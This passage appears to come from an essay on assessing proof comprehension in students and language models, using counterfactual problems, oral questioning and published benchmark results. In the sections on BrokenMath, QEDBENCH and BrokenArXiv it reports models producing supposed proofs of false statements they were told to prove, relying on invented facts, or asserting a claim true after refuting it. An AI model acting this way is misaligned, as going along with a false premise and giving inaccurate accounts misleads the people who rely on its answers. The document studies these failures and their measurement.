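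If proof comprehension is one ability rather than several, an examiner can use whichever questions are easiest to mark. Davies cites preliminary results from Mejía-Ramos and Weber, who gave all three of the 2017 tests to fewer than 150 students and found strong correlations between every pair of tests. Partly on this evidence, Davies argues that comprehension is a single ability in early undergraduate mathematics, but finds it odd that recalling a definition should then measure the same thing as summarising a whole proof.

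Each of the three tests mixed different kinds of question, so the correlations show that students who understand one proof tend to understand others, but not that students who can define the terms can also summarise the argument. Even if those two abilities did go together among students, this might be because students acquire them in the same lectures. A student who learned differently, such as by memorising all the definitions the night before, could still have one ability without the other, and so could a language model.

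### Can students tell a proof from a faulty one?

Someone who understands a proof should be able to see when a similar argument fails. In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, Selden and Selden (2003) tested this with eight undergraduates who were studying mathematics or training to teach it, using the theorem that if n² is a multiple of 3, then n is a multiple of 3. This claim replaces step 3 when a student adapts the √2 proof to √3.

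The undergraduates read four arguments by other students. Only one is a proof, and it checks the squares of 3k + 1 and 3k + 2, as in the proof for √3.

Another argument rewrites n² = 3x as n × n = 3x and concludes that 3 divides n. Every line is true, but nothing justifies the last one, and justifying it would amount to proving the theorem. The same reasoning would "prove" that 4 divides n whenever 4 divides n², which is false, since 4 divides 36 but not 6.

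A third argument proves the converse, that if n is a multiple of 3, then n² is too. The remaining argument treats odd and even numbers separately, which is irrelevant to multiples of 3, and uses the letter n for two different numbers in one equation. Selden and Selden suspect that its author may have been mimicking a proof about multiples of 2.

They concluded that the undergraduates tended to focus on surface features and had a very limited ability to tell whether an argument was a proof. Most spent a long time trying to make sense of the equation that used n with two meanings. They didn't seem to notice that it had no effect on the argument, since the next line only repeated an earlier assumption. One student did notice, and called it "a bunch of nothing".

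Eight students is a small sample, but an eye-tracking study by Inglis and Alcock, which Davies describes, supports the same conclusion. It compared 18 first-year undergraduates with 12 mathematicians and found that the undergraduates moved their attention back and forth between lines less often. A reader has to move between lines this way to notice that one doesn't follow from the previous ones.

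Researchers at the University of Colorado were more encouraged by interviews in which 24 number theory students judged ten arguments. Between 60% and 90% of the students accepted each valid argument as a proof, depending on the argument and how the course was taught. But a student who accepts every argument would accept all the valid ones, so these figures mean little without the rate at which the students rejected invalid arguments.

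In *How Mathematicians Determine if an Argument Is a Valid Proof*, Weber (2008) watched eight mathematicians check proofs and found that they too used informal reasoning and examples as well as formal deduction. The check with 4 and 36 is this kind of reasoning. A student who thinks of it has probably seen what the faulty argument is missing, so an examiner should ask students how they reached their verdict as well as what it was.

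Some teachers already ask students to judge proofs. Kellam (2020), in *Examining the Role of Assessment in a Transition-to-proof Course*, followed a mathematician who gave students "Grade a Proof" questions on homework. Fagan (2019), in *Assessing ITP Students' Validating Ability*, developed a multiple-choice test of the same skill. Fagan surveyed 228 mathematicians about common faults in proofs, then used students' answers to an open-ended version to write plausible wrong options, which is a good way to stop students from finding the right answer by elimination.

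### Language models as proof checkers

Models have a similar weakness. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 888 AI-written proofs and had people with doctoral-level training in mathematics check every step. They distinguished fatal errors, which invalidate the argument, from slips that an author could easily repair. The researchers then asked 11 models, counting one model at two settings as two, to judge the proofs and give reasons.

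The table shows three of the results. The last column counts a rejection only if the model's reasons also agreed with the experts' analysis. Another model made that comparison, and its decisions matched human assessors' decisions 96.7% of the time.

| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected for good reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest setting) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
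| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

GPT-5.5 therefore gave wrong or incomplete reasons for about a quarter of its correct rejections. An examiner who had asked only "is this a proof?" would have overrated it. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted nearly every valid proof, but also most of the flawed ones.

Kong and colleagues ranked the models by the harmonic mean of two success rates, one for valid proofs and one for flawed proofs, with the second taking into account whether the model gave good reasons. For rates p and q this is 2pq/(p + q), which is zero for a checker that accepts everything. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the best score, 65.1. The researchers deliberately chose difficult proofs, on which an automatic checker had given different verdicts over several runs, so models would presumably do better on a typical homework exercise. The study has no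 figures for students or mathematicians working alone, so it can't show whether people would have done better.

The researchers also compared the models' ability to check proofs with their ability to write them, using 31 doctoral-level problems. The models that wrote more correct proofs were generally better at rejecting flawed ones, with a rank correlation of 0.78. But they also tended to accept fewer valid proofs, and the correlation between proving and the combined score was only 0.21. These figures are rough because there were so few models. GPT-5.5 was the best prover but was often too strict when checking. It rejected 95 valid proofs across the whole collection, nearly always because it treated a normal omission or a harmless choice of notation as a real mistake.

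It also missed a kind of error that it rarely made. Structural errors, such as an incomplete argument, were the main fault in only 2 of its 94 failed proofs, but it overlooked 25 such errors in the proofs it checked. Writing good proofs and recognising bad ones are therefore partly separate abilities in models, and a correct proof is weak evidence that a model could find the mistake in someone else's.

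Checking the same proof repeatedly can help detect errors. Kong and colleagues trained a checker on the experts' judgements, ran it eight times on each proof, and accepted the proof only if all eight runs did. On 94 proofs not used in training, this method rejected 85.0% of the flawed ones and accepted 79.4% of the valid ones. If the runs are independent and each has a 30% chance of detecting an error, the chance that at least one of eight detects it is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%. But if each run also has a 3% chance of wrongly rejecting a valid proof, eight runs would reject about 22% of valid proofs.

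### Steps that a model writes and then rejects

A model can also answer a question about logic correctly yet get the same logic wrong in its own proof. Arkoudas and Batzoglou had models write proofs in a very simple logical language, and a program found the first serious error in each. The program ignored small departures from the required format, so that a typing mistake would not count as bad reasoning. The researchers also asked the models separately whether one statement follows from another, and compared the answers with the steps in the proofs.

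For example, a proof might infer "a is odd" from "if a is odd, then a² is odd" and "a² is odd". The conclusion is true for whole numbers, but it doesn't follow logically from those two statements. A model might write this step in a long proof, then correctly reject it when asked about it in isolation. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found such contradictions even in the best models, including on tasks where those models scored well. They propose an Epistemic Stability Index to measure how consistent a model's proofs are with its separate judgements.

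As with potemkin understanding, the model does better when asked a direct question than when it has to use what it knows. One explanation is that writing a long proof involves many tasks at once, and the model loses track of a rule it can apply in isolation. Students do this too. A follow-up question can therefore raise an examiner's opinion of the person or model that wrote a faulty proof.

In the follow-up, the examiner should ask "does this step really follow?" about correct steps as well as bad ones, and see whether the model accepts the correct ones. Asking only about bad steps gives the answer away. It also wouldn't reveal that a model is too strict, as GPT-5.5 was with valid proofs, because such a model would reject the bad steps along with many good ones.

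### Oral examination

An oral examination, or viva voce, lets the examiner base each question on the last answer. Turing (1950) discusses it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* when he answers the objection that a machine might write a sonnet without any thought behind it. He points out that people already use the viva voce to discover whether someone really understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion".

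In Turing's example, an examiner asks the writer of a sonnet whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day". The writer says that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would, and the writer replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the writer explains that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Turing did not think that Geoffrey Jefferson, the professor who had raised the objection, would call a machine "an easy contrivance" if it could keep answering like this.

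An oral exam on the proof that √2 is irrational might begin with why the fraction has to be in lowest terms. A student could have memorized the answer, that otherwise there would be no contradiction at the end. The examiner could then ask, "What if we had only cancelled factors of 3?" The algebra would still show that a and b are both even, but that would not be a contradiction, because they might have been even from the start. Mejía-Ramos and colleagues suggest a similar question for written tests when students might find an answer just by matching symbols. The examiner can propose a bad choice at some point in the proof and ask why the proof would then fail.

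Universities have a new reason to hold oral examinations, because a student can now hand in a correct proof that a chatbot wrote, and a teacher can't reliably tell from reading it. Ten minutes of questions would usually show whether the student can explain the proof, though they may not settle who wrote it.

The main worry about a viva is whether the marks are reliable. Mathematicians disagree even when marking written work, which they can reread. *Mathematics Professors' Evaluation of Students' Proofs* (2016) found that professors' scores differed by at least 3 points on more than half of seven student proofs. Marking required them to judge how serious an error was and what thinking had led to it. In a viva, the examiner can ask the student about that thinking. But each student gets different follow-up questions, and unless someone records the conversation, nobody can mark it again.

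Adding a second examiner makes the marks somewhat more reliable. If two examiners' marks have a correlation of 0.6, the usual formula for combining measurements gives their average a reliability of 2 × 0.6/(1 + 0.6) = 0.75. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that both examiners share, for example towards students who speak confidently. Oral examinations can also be unfair to students who are anxious or working in a second language, and to those who go first, since later candidates may have heard the questions. Examiners can reduce these problems by giving everyone the same opening questions, allowing time to think, and letting students write as well as talk.

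An oral examination is easier to repeat with a language model than with a student, who would remember the first attempt. The examiner can start a fresh conversation, ask the same question in different words, and see whether the answer stays the same. A model may still respond to hints in the examiner's wording, as students do, so it is worth objecting to some correct answers as well as to wrong ones.

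### Memorised explanations and clumsy ones

All these methods rely on the candidate's answers, and people can memorise explanations as well as proofs. The risk is especially high with the √2 proof, because many textbooks and websites explain it. A good explanation of a less famous proof would be much stronger evidence of understanding. When the proof is famous, the examiner has to go beyond the usual questions, for instance by using a new example or altering the theorem.

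The opposite mistake is to fail someone who understands the proof but explains it badly. *A Case of Misalignment of Reasoning, Affect, and Performance in the Transition-to-Proof* (Satyam, 2021) reports four interviews with one student over a semester. The student's reasoning improved, but his written proofs were still incorrect at the end, and he was confident throughout. A teacher who saw only the proofs would have missed his progress, and could not have relied on his confidence to tell whether they were correct.

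If an examiner suspects that a student understands more than they can explain, the examiner can set tasks that require few words. The student could point to the faulty line in a proof, choose the better of two summaries, or work through the √2 proof with 99 and 70. A fluent speaker who doesn't understand the proof has little advantage in these tasks.

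## Counterfactual questions: changing the problem

A student who has memorised the √2 proof and a good explanation of it can still get stuck when the problem changes. In a counterfactual question, the examiner changes a hypothesis, definition, number or claim in a familiar problem and asks what follows. Replacing 2 with 3 is a mild change, because a careful imitator can carry the whole proof over. Replacing 2 with 4 or 12 is harder for an imitator, because one step of the proof stops working.

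### Replacing 2 by 4 and by 12

Suppose a student changes every 2 to a 4 and "even" to "divisible by 4". The proof starts with a fraction a/b in lowest terms equal to √4 and reaches a² = 4b², so 4 divides a². The next step, that 4 divides a, doesn't follow, because 4 divides 2² but not 2. The claim that √4 is irrational is also false, since √4 = 2. The student can find the bad step by running the argument on 2/1, the fraction the proof is supposed to rule out.

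With 12, the student gets a² = 12b², so 12 divides a². Again, it doesn't follow that 12 divides a. If a = 6, then a² = 36 = 3 × 12, but 12 does not divide 6. This time, however, the square root is irrational, and the student can repair the proof by using the prime 3 instead of 12.

1. Since a² = 12b², 3 divides a², and so 3 divides a. Write a = 3k.
2. Then 9k² = 12b², and dividing by 3 gives 3k² = 4b².
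3. Subtract 3b² from both sides to get b² = 3k² − 3b². So 3 divides b², and therefore b.
4. Now 3 divides both a and b, which contradicts the choice of a fraction in lowest terms.

The prime 2 would not have worked for √12. It gives a = 2k and then k² = 3b², which doesn't show that b is even. The argument needs a prime that appears an odd number of times in the factorization, and 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 contains 3 once but 2 twice. Since 18 = 2 × 3 × 3 contains 2 once and 3 twice, a student who has only learned to "use 3" will get stuck on √18.

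The question about 12 separates understanding from guessing better than the question about 4. Nearly everyone knows that √4 is 2, so a student can call the claim about 4 false without looking at the proof. A student who notices the bad step and assumes that a broken proof means a false claim will also be right about 4, but wrong about 12. A student who copies the pattern will say the claim about 12 is true but give a proof with a false step. A full answer requires seeing that the step fails, that the claim might still be true, and that the argument works with another prime.

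Invented figures illustrate how much the choice of question can matter. If students who understand the proof answer the question about 4 correctly with probability 0.98 and the others with probability 0.9, a correct answer has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1. If the probabilities for the question about 12 are 0.7 and 0.05, the ratio is 14.

The examiner has to ask for a proof, because a student who only copies the pattern would get a true-or-false question right. Some students will write √12 as 2√3 and rely on √3 being irrational. That is a good answer, so an examiner who wants to test understanding of the original argument should ask students to repair it.

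### What different changes test

Changing the letters, or replacing 2 by another prime, catches reciters but not good imitators.

Asking whether a theorem still holds without one of its hypotheses tests whether the student knows what each hypothesis is for. For example, if n is odd and prime, then √n is irrational. This is still true without "odd" but false without "prime", because 9 is odd and its square root is 3. A student who thinks every hypothesis must be necessary will wrongly answer that the theorem fails without "odd".

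Changing a definition or rule tests whether the student can reason from what the question states instead of from habit. For example, an examiner could ask about arithmetic on a clock with seven hours, where 7 counts as 0, 8 as 1 and 9 as 2. On this clock 3 × 3 = 2, so 2 has a square root. The usual proof that √2 is irrational fails at step 1, because every number on the clock is twice some number (1 is 2 × 4), so fractions have no lowest terms.

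The examiner can also present a false claim as true, for example by asking the student to prove that √1,764 is irrational. No correct proof exists, because √1,764 is 42, but a student who trusts the examiner may still write an invalid one.

### Two measures

The usual measure in AI research is the drop in accuracy from the original problems to the altered ones:

drop = accuracy on originals − accuracy on altered versions

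A second measure looks only at problems whose original the student or model solved, and gives the share of their altered versions that it failed:

failure share = (original solved, altered failed) / (original solved)

Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 original problems and 75 of the altered versions. Its score drops by 15 points, but the failure share, meaning the fraction of solved originals whose altered versions it fails, could be anywhere from 17% to 28%. If it had solved the originals of all 75 altered problems it got right, it failed 15 of the 90. If it had missed the originals of ten of them, it failed 25 of the 90. The drop is still 15 points in the second case because the ten new successes offset ten of the failures.

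The failure share is more sensitive to luck. If a model has an independent 0.9 probability of solving each problem, original or altered, its drop is zero on average but its failure share averages 10%. Researchers can correct for this by running the originals a second time and measuring how often the model fails a problem it solved the first time.

### Other reasons for a drop

The altered problem may be harder. Proving that √12 is irrational takes more thought than the original proof, so some students who understand the original will fail. One control is to add a second altered problem that is just as unfamiliar but needs no new idea, such as √7, and compare how far scores drop on each. Another is to give the original and the altered version to people who have seen neither and measure how much harder they find the altered one.

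Small edits can also make a question ambiguous, so someone other than its author should solve each altered problem independently. Unfamiliar notation can hide a student's ability. To check, the examiner can ask an easy question that depends on the new rule, such as "What is 5 + 4 on the seven-hour clock?" A student who says 9 has not understood the rule, so failing the harder question would reveal little about whether they understand the proof.

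Finally, small differences may be due to chance. At 80% accuracy on 279 problems, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/279), or about 2.4 percentage points, so a drop of two or three points is weak evidence of a real decline.

### Changing the rules

An early experiment of this kind in language models included a check that they had understood the new rule. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, took tasks that models did well and changed the conventions. In one, the models added two-digit numbers in bases other than ten. Base nine uses only the digits 0 to 8, so 25 + 36 is 62 instead of 61. (5 + 6 is eleven, which is one nine and two units.)

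When told to think step by step, GPT-4, the strongest of the four models tested, got 98.2% of 1,000 sums right in base ten and 38.6% in base nine. To check whether it understood base nine, the researchers asked it which number follows a given one (in base nine, 20 follows 18). GPT-4 got 90% of these right, so misunderstanding base nine could explain only a small part of the drop.

Other changed rules had similar effects. When GPT-4 had to predict the output of programs in an invented version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, its accuracy fell from 73.5% to 24.8%. On a logic task, its accuracy fell from 98.8% to 82.7% when the premises contradicted common sense.

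The models did better in bases eight and sixteen, which programmers often use, than in bases nine and eleven, which are closer to ten. Familiarity with a base therefore seems to have mattered more than its distance from ten. Wu and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 had some general ability but also relied on procedures tied to the usual conditions, and that reasoning and reciting can coexist.

The models are more than three years old, so these results are now mainly of historical interest, but they still show how to run such a test.

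### Changing the numbers or the method

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) turned problems from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, into templates with replaceable names and numbers. According to later papers, models' results varied between versions of the same problem. Putnam-AXIOM (2024) made similar changes to problems from the Putnam, an American undergraduate contest. In both cases, the original method still solves the altered problem, so a model could pass by imitating that method.

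*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) added changes that make the original method fail. Twelve PhD students wrote two new versions of each of 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a widely used collection of competition problems. One version could be solved by the original method, while the other looked almost as similar to the original but needed a different, harder method. Both had new answers, so repeating the old answer would always be wrong. A second person checked every problem.

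| Model | Original | Altered, same method works | Altered, new method needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

The two strongest models' scores barely fell when the original method still worked, but dropped by around 15 points when it didn't. The second kind of problem was harder by design, so memorisation can't explain the whole drop, and the models' errors are more informative than its size.

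In one original problem, three of ten people at a round table are chosen at random to give presentations, and the task is to find the probability that they sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 sets of three consecutive seats, so the answer is 1/12. In the altered version, the presentations are given in order, and the task is to find the probability that the first and second presenters are neighbours and so are the second and third. The three must still sit together, but the second presenter must also be in the middle, which happens one time in three, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated the new condition as equivalent to the old one and answered 1/12.

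In another pair, the original problem asks for all whole numbers that satisfy an equation, and the altered version asks for the smallest one that satisfies a slightly different equation. The answer to the altered version is 10. In five of 20 attempts, o1-mini solved the new equation but gave two solutions, 10 and 13, as though the problem still asked for all of them.

Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors each from o1-mini and Claude on problems where the model had solved an easier version. They judged that about 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude's came from remembered methods or assumptions, but those are only eight and five errors, and another reader might judge the causes differently. Claude also solved the round-table problem in 10 of 20 attempts, and only three of its ten failures followed the old reasoning, so a single attempt could easily have given the wrong impression.

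The researchers also gave models the original problem and its solution as an example. This helped nearly every model when the same method worked on the changed problem. When it didn't, the example fixed between 24% and 40% of the large commercial models' errors but evidently misled them into many new ones, and the net gain for most models was less than 5 points.

### Adding irrelevant numbers and removing the question

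*Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (Sun, Dai and colleagues, November 2025) added irrelevant sentences to GSM8K problems. Adding one sentence without a number made little difference to most models. Adding one with a number, taken from another problem, lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, from 94.1% to 84.5%. OpenAI's o3 dropped only from 97.4% to 95.7%. With twice as many irrelevant sentences as original ones, o3 still solved 93.9% of the problems, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 67.3%.

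The researchers also deleted the final sentence of each problem, which says what to find. The 13 models still gave the expected answer on 20% to 37% of the problems, and o3 did so on 35%. Sun and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised the problems or very similar ones.

A model that supplies a problem's missing question may have memorised it, or may have guessed it from the rest of the problem. In one of the study's examples, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which increase its value by 150%. Many readers would guess that the missing question is about his profit. The study did not test how often people guess the question, or how often models do so on newly written problems. If models completed new problems just as often, their success on the old ones could be explained without memorisation.

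### Dropping hypotheses

Dropping a hypothesis is easy to automate, but someone still has to check whether the new claim is false. In *Learning to Disprove*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used this method to train models to find counterexamples. They removed hypotheses one at a time from about 322,000 Lean theorems, which produced about 575,000 possible tasks. For each task, a model had to propose a counterexample and write a proof that Lean would accept.

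Suppose a theorem says that whenever x satisfies H₁ and H₂, it also satisfies C. If we drop H₁, a counterexample must satisfy H₂ but not C. It must also fail to satisfy H₁, because otherwise the theorem would guarantee C. In the earlier example, H₁ is "prime", H₂ is "odd" and C is "has an irrational square root". The counterexample 9 is odd, has a rational square root, and is not prime.

The researchers first removed any hypotheses that the original proof never used. This doesn't guarantee that the remaining ones are necessary, since another proof might do without them. For instance, a proof that √p is irrational for every odd prime p might use the fact that p is odd, even though √2 is irrational too. Some of the 575,000 tasks therefore have no solution, and only a verified counterexample shows that a particular task has one.

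During training, a model also got partial credit for proving that its candidate counterexample violated the dropped hypothesis, which rewarded it for considering the right kind of object even when it couldn't finish the task. On 1,058 counterexample problems based on textbooks, the trained system solved 222 on its first attempt, compared with 127 for the best other system tested. With nine attempts each, the figures were 302 and 224. The researchers reported counts instead of percentages because some of the problems contained errors.

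The gain from 127 to 222 suggests that practice in proving true theorems doesn't fully develop the skill of finding counterexamples. Similarly, the student Carla wrote an efficient proof but said she always got zero on counterexample questions. The trained system used two fairly small models, so its score doesn't show what the largest models can do.

### False claims presented as true

Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, tested whether models would "prove" false claims. They used an AI model to turn problems from 2025 competitions into plausible but false statements, which a former medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad checked and improved by hand. The test contains 504 of these statements. For example, one original problem asks for a proof that a certain kind of polynomial has at least one non-real root, and the false version asks for a proof that all its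 roots are real.

A panel of AI judges, which agreed with human labels 95% of the time, sorted the responses. The best ones refuted the claim and recovered the original theorem. Some recovered the theorem without refuting the claim, and others only noticed that the claim was false. The worst gave a supposed proof of the false claim. An examiner could grade answers to the question about √1,764 in much the same way.

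GPT-5, the best of ten models, "proved" 29% of the false statements, and DeepSeek-V3.1 "proved" 70%. Among the statements that came from proof problems, GPT-5 "proved" 47.7% of the false versions of problems it had failed, and still "proved" 21.5% of the false versions of problems it had solved.

Some of these failures may come from taking an instruction at face value. When Petrov and colleagues told models to check that a problem was correct before solving it, DeepSeek-V3.1's rate of these failures fell by 34 points. The model could evidently detect many of the errors but didn't usually check for them. Students who have only had to prove true statements may not check for errors either.

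Expert graders' comments in *QEDBENCH* (2026) describe such failures. One task was to prove a partly false claim about minimum spanning trees, which connect all the points in a network using links with the smallest total weight. According to its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5 relied on invented facts. GPT-5 Pro identified the claim as false, then proved something else that was also wrong. On a false claim in algebra, a version of o3 completed every step needed to refute it but still asserted that it was true.

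The newest results, from *Beyond Benchmarks* (May 2026), are for research mathematics. Its BrokenArXiv test has 87 false statements based on the abstracts of recent papers. A model passes if it says that the statement is false or that it can't prove it. GPT-5.5 passed 71.7% of the time, GPT-5.4 37.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 16.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 4.5%. GPT-5.4 had scored 95% on the 2026 USA Math Olympiad, so a model can be excellent at proving true statements and still claim to prove most of the false ones it is given. GPT-5.5's higher score shows that this weakness can shrink quickly. Stronger models have come out since May, so 71.7% probably no longer reflects the best systems.

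### Why false claims need true ones beside them

As with judging proofs, a high score on a test with only false statements may just mean that the model tends to object. *BrokenMath* partly guards against this by also giving models the original problems. GPT-5 solved 58% of those, which a model that always objected could not have done. BrokenArXiv has no true statements, but the same models have to prove true ones elsewhere in *Beyond Benchmarks*.

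Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Euston*, show how misleading an all-false test can be. They trained a small model on 3,026 pairs of true and corrupted statements from research papers. They then tested it on 200 true and 200 false statements and calculated what they call the discrimination gap:

gap = P(says "false" given a false statement) − P(says "false" given a true statement)

A model that always says "false" has a gap of zero, as does one that guesses at random. The gap rose from −0.5 points before training to 27.5 points after it. On a separate test of only false statements, the model's score rose by 46.5 points, from 40.4% to 86.9%. Part of that much larger gain came from the model saying "false" more often, whether or not the statement was false.

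After training, the model rejected 79% of the false statements but also 51.5% of the true ones, so it was about 1.5 times as likely to reject a false statement as a true one. If a statement has an even chance of being false, a rejection raises that chance to only about 60%. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a checker that rejects half of all valid mathematics is not yet useful as a filter.

Teachers can use the same control. If every "prove or disprove" statement in a course is false, students will learn to answer "disprove". An examiner could avoid this by asking about both √1,764, which is 42, and √1,765, which is irrational.

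### Students on unfamiliar problems

People also do worse on unfamiliar problems. Around 1990, Annie Selden, John Selden and Alice Mason began a series of studies in which calculus students attempted problems that needed only first-year calculus but didn't resemble their exercises. In one problem, students had to find values of a and b that make the line 2x + 3y = a tangent to the curve y = bx² at x = 3.

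The line has slope −2/3 and the curve has slope 2bx, which is 6b at x = 3, so b = −1/9. The point of contact is then (3, −1), and a = 2 × 3 + 3 × (−1) = 3. Every step is routine, but no standard procedure has exactly this form.

About two-thirds of a group of students with A or B grades didn't solve a single problem completely. In a later study of students who had gone on to differential equations, more than half solved none. A separate test of routine skills showed that many of them knew the calculus involved. Like the check in Wu and colleagues' experiment, this made simple ignorance a less likely explanation. The students did not think to use the calculus they knew, and often tried algebra instead.

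These were small groups of students in traditionally taught courses, and the unfamiliar problems were surely harder than the routine ones. Still, nobody would conclude that a student with an A in calculus had memorised all the answers. The students had learned methods along with the usual cues for using them, and the new problems lacked those cues.

### Memory or practice?

A large drop could mean that a model has memorised the familiar problems, or only that it has had more practice with them. The argument for memorisation is that someone with a general method should be able to use it in any base. Someone who understands carrying knows that it doesn't depend on base ten, just as someone who understands the √2 proof can say which properties of 2 it needs.

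However, practice makes people faster and more reliable even at things they understand. Most adults would make more mistakes in base nine than in base ten. Wu and colleagues expect that people would manage given enough time, but they didn't test anyone. They did find that 16 worked examples raised GPT-4's accuracy in base nine from 38.6% to 88.4%. Sixteen examples can't contain the answers to 1,000 other sums, so GPT-4 must have had a method it could adapt. GPT-4 also got 83.4% of four-digit sums right in base ten. There are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, so it is unlikely to have stored most of the answers. A well-practised procedure for base ten explains these results better than memorised answers do.

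Comparing problems a model has trained on with ones it hasn't can help show whether it relied on memory, which the size of a drop alone can't settle. MetaMath-13B, another small mathematics model in Huang and colleagues' study, solved 32.3% of the original problems from the part of MATH meant for training, but only 7.3% when details were changed and the same method still worked. On problems reserved for testing, it solved 5.2% of the originals and 7.8% of the altered versions. A drop of 25 points on training problems and none on test problems is hard to explain except by memory of the training problems.

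The stronger o1-mini did not show this pattern. On the versions that needed a new method, it lost about 15 points on training problems and 17 on test problems. General difficulty with harder problems explains these similar drops better than memory of particular problems does. However, the test problems had been public since 2021, so o1-mini may have seen them too.

The kind of error also matters. In base-nine arithmetic, someone who lacks practice will probably forget to carry now and then, while someone who is reciting will give the base-ten answer. Likewise, a student asked about √12 who makes an algebraic slip in step 2 has shown more understanding than one who writes that 12 divides a because 12 divides a². An examiner can also give a hint, such as "try a = 6", and see whether the student repairs the proof, as someone who was merely out of practice usually can.

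### When there is no drop

If accuracy stays the same after a change that gives the problem a different answer, the examiner has ruled out recitation of the original answer. Whether other explanations are also ruled out depends on the change. A student who does as well on √7 as on √2 may still be imitating the proof for √2. A model may have seen both versions, since proving that √12 is irrational is a common exercise. When a model solves nearly every problem, as o3 did on GSM8K, the altered problems may be too easy to reveal a difference.

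Even a change that exposes imitators may not expose a general procedure, such as the short program that recognises squares by adding odd numbers. A program that looked for a prime appearing an odd number of times in a number's factorisation, then put it into a proof template, would handle 4, 12, 18 and 1,764 correctly, so its performance would not drop. But on the seven-hour clock it would still wrongly report that 2 has no square root.

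## Spatial questions: drawing, moving and imagining the objects

### Wertheimer's parallelogram

A spatial question is one that people answer by drawing, moving or imagining the objects a theorem is about. The best-known example comes from a school lesson on the area of a parallelogram that Max Wertheimer, a founder of Gestalt psychology, described in *Productive Thinking* (1945). The teacher had shown the pupils how to cut a right-angled triangle off one end of the parallelogram and move it to the other. This makes a rectangle with the same base and height, so the area is base times height. In Schoenfeld's account, the pupils did well in the lesson and could reproduce the argument correctly.

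Wertheimer then showed them a parallelogram in an unusual position. Suppose, for example, its corners are at (0, 0), (3, 0), (8, 4) and (5, 4) on squared paper, so that it stands on a short side and leans far to the right. A pupil who drops perpendiculars from the two upper corners, as usual, finds that both miss the base, so there is no triangle to cut off. The area is still 3 × 4 = 12, but the usual drawing no longer shows why. The method works if the pupil turns the paper and uses a long side as the base.

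One pupil objected that the class hadn't covered that yet, as if the lesson had been about one particular drawing. Others drew the usual perpendiculars and were then baffled. They knew the procedure but not its purpose, which is to produce a piece that fits the gap at the other end. Some wrote that the area was base times height, which is true, but couldn't show it for this figure. They would have received full marks in an examination that required only the area. A few turned the paper or drew lines that suited the new figure, so they evidently understood the purpose of the cut.

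The National Research Council's *Learning and Transfer* (2000) presents the example as a comparison of two groups. One learned to see how the parallelogram could become a rectangle, and the other learned to drop a perpendicular and apply the formula. Only the first group could deal with new figures. In Schoenfeld's version, the pupils who got stuck had already seen the triangle move, so seeing the right picture in a lesson may not be enough. Neither account gives numbers, so the example is more useful as a model for writing questions than as evidence of how many pupils lack understanding.

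Wertheimer also used other shapes to which the same argument applies. If you cut a half-circle out of the left side of a rectangle 6 units by 4 and attach it to the right side, the area is still 24, because the piece that sticks out would fill the hole. If half-circles stick out of both sides instead, there is no hole to fill and the area is more than 24. A pupil who understands the argument can tell these cases apart, while one who has only learned that "you move the end piece across" may give 24 for both.

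His son Michael Wertheimer (1996), in *A Contemporary Perspective on the Psychology of Productive Thinking*, describes a harder puzzle from the book's 1959 edition. A round church window is 1 metre across. Vertical lines 1 metre long touch it on the left and right, and half-circles join their ends at the top and bottom. The task is to find the area inside this outline but outside the window. People who know some geometry often start by calculating the areas of the half-circles and the four corners around the window. But the two half-circles would exactly fill the window, so the area is that of a square with sides of 1 metre.

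### Cards and hinges

Pushing the top of a deck of cards sideways turns its front face from a rectangle into a parallelogram. The area stays the same, because the deck has lost no cards, but the slanting sides get longer. Pushing over a rectangular frame of four hinged sticks also makes a parallelogram. The sides keep their lengths, but the height and area shrink to zero as the frame is flattened. The two parallelograms can look much the same. Wyndhamn notes in *Mediating artifacts and interaction in a computer environment* that many people seem to assume that if the perimeter stays the same, the area must too.

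Wyndhamn describes a Japanese experiment by Sayeki, Ueno and Nagasaki in which pupils learned about area with real cards. A week later they remembered much more than pupils who had learned the usual way, with scissors and paper. The pupils who used cards understood the formula well, but they misjudged what happened to the area when they pushed over the cover of a matchbox, which behaves like the hinged frame.

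In Wyndhamn's own study, nine pairs of 12-year-olds explored both movements on a computer. They then had to draw a rectangle with the same area as a parallelogram whose sides were 10 and 7 centimetres and whose height was 6. Eight pairs succeeded. In the ninth, a girl called Diana drew a rectangle 10 by 7 and said that area and perimeter "are the same all the time". The correct area was 60 square centimetres. Hers was 70, the area of a frame with those sides when it is pushed back upright. The pairs had only just practised with the program, and one child in a pair may have done most of the thinking, so eight out of nine probably overstates how well the children understood. But a teacher can see exactly what to correct from Diana's drawing and remark.

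### When students' drawings contradict what they know

Two Dutch teachers, Pierre van Hiele and Dina van Hiele-Geldof, proposed that students of geometry pass through levels of thinking. At first, students recognise a shape by its overall look. Later they list its properties, and then they see how some properties follow from others. They can construct their own proofs only after that. In *Spadework Prior to Deduction in Geometry*, Shaughnessy and Burger (1985) used these levels in interviews with more than seventy students, from young children to undergraduates.

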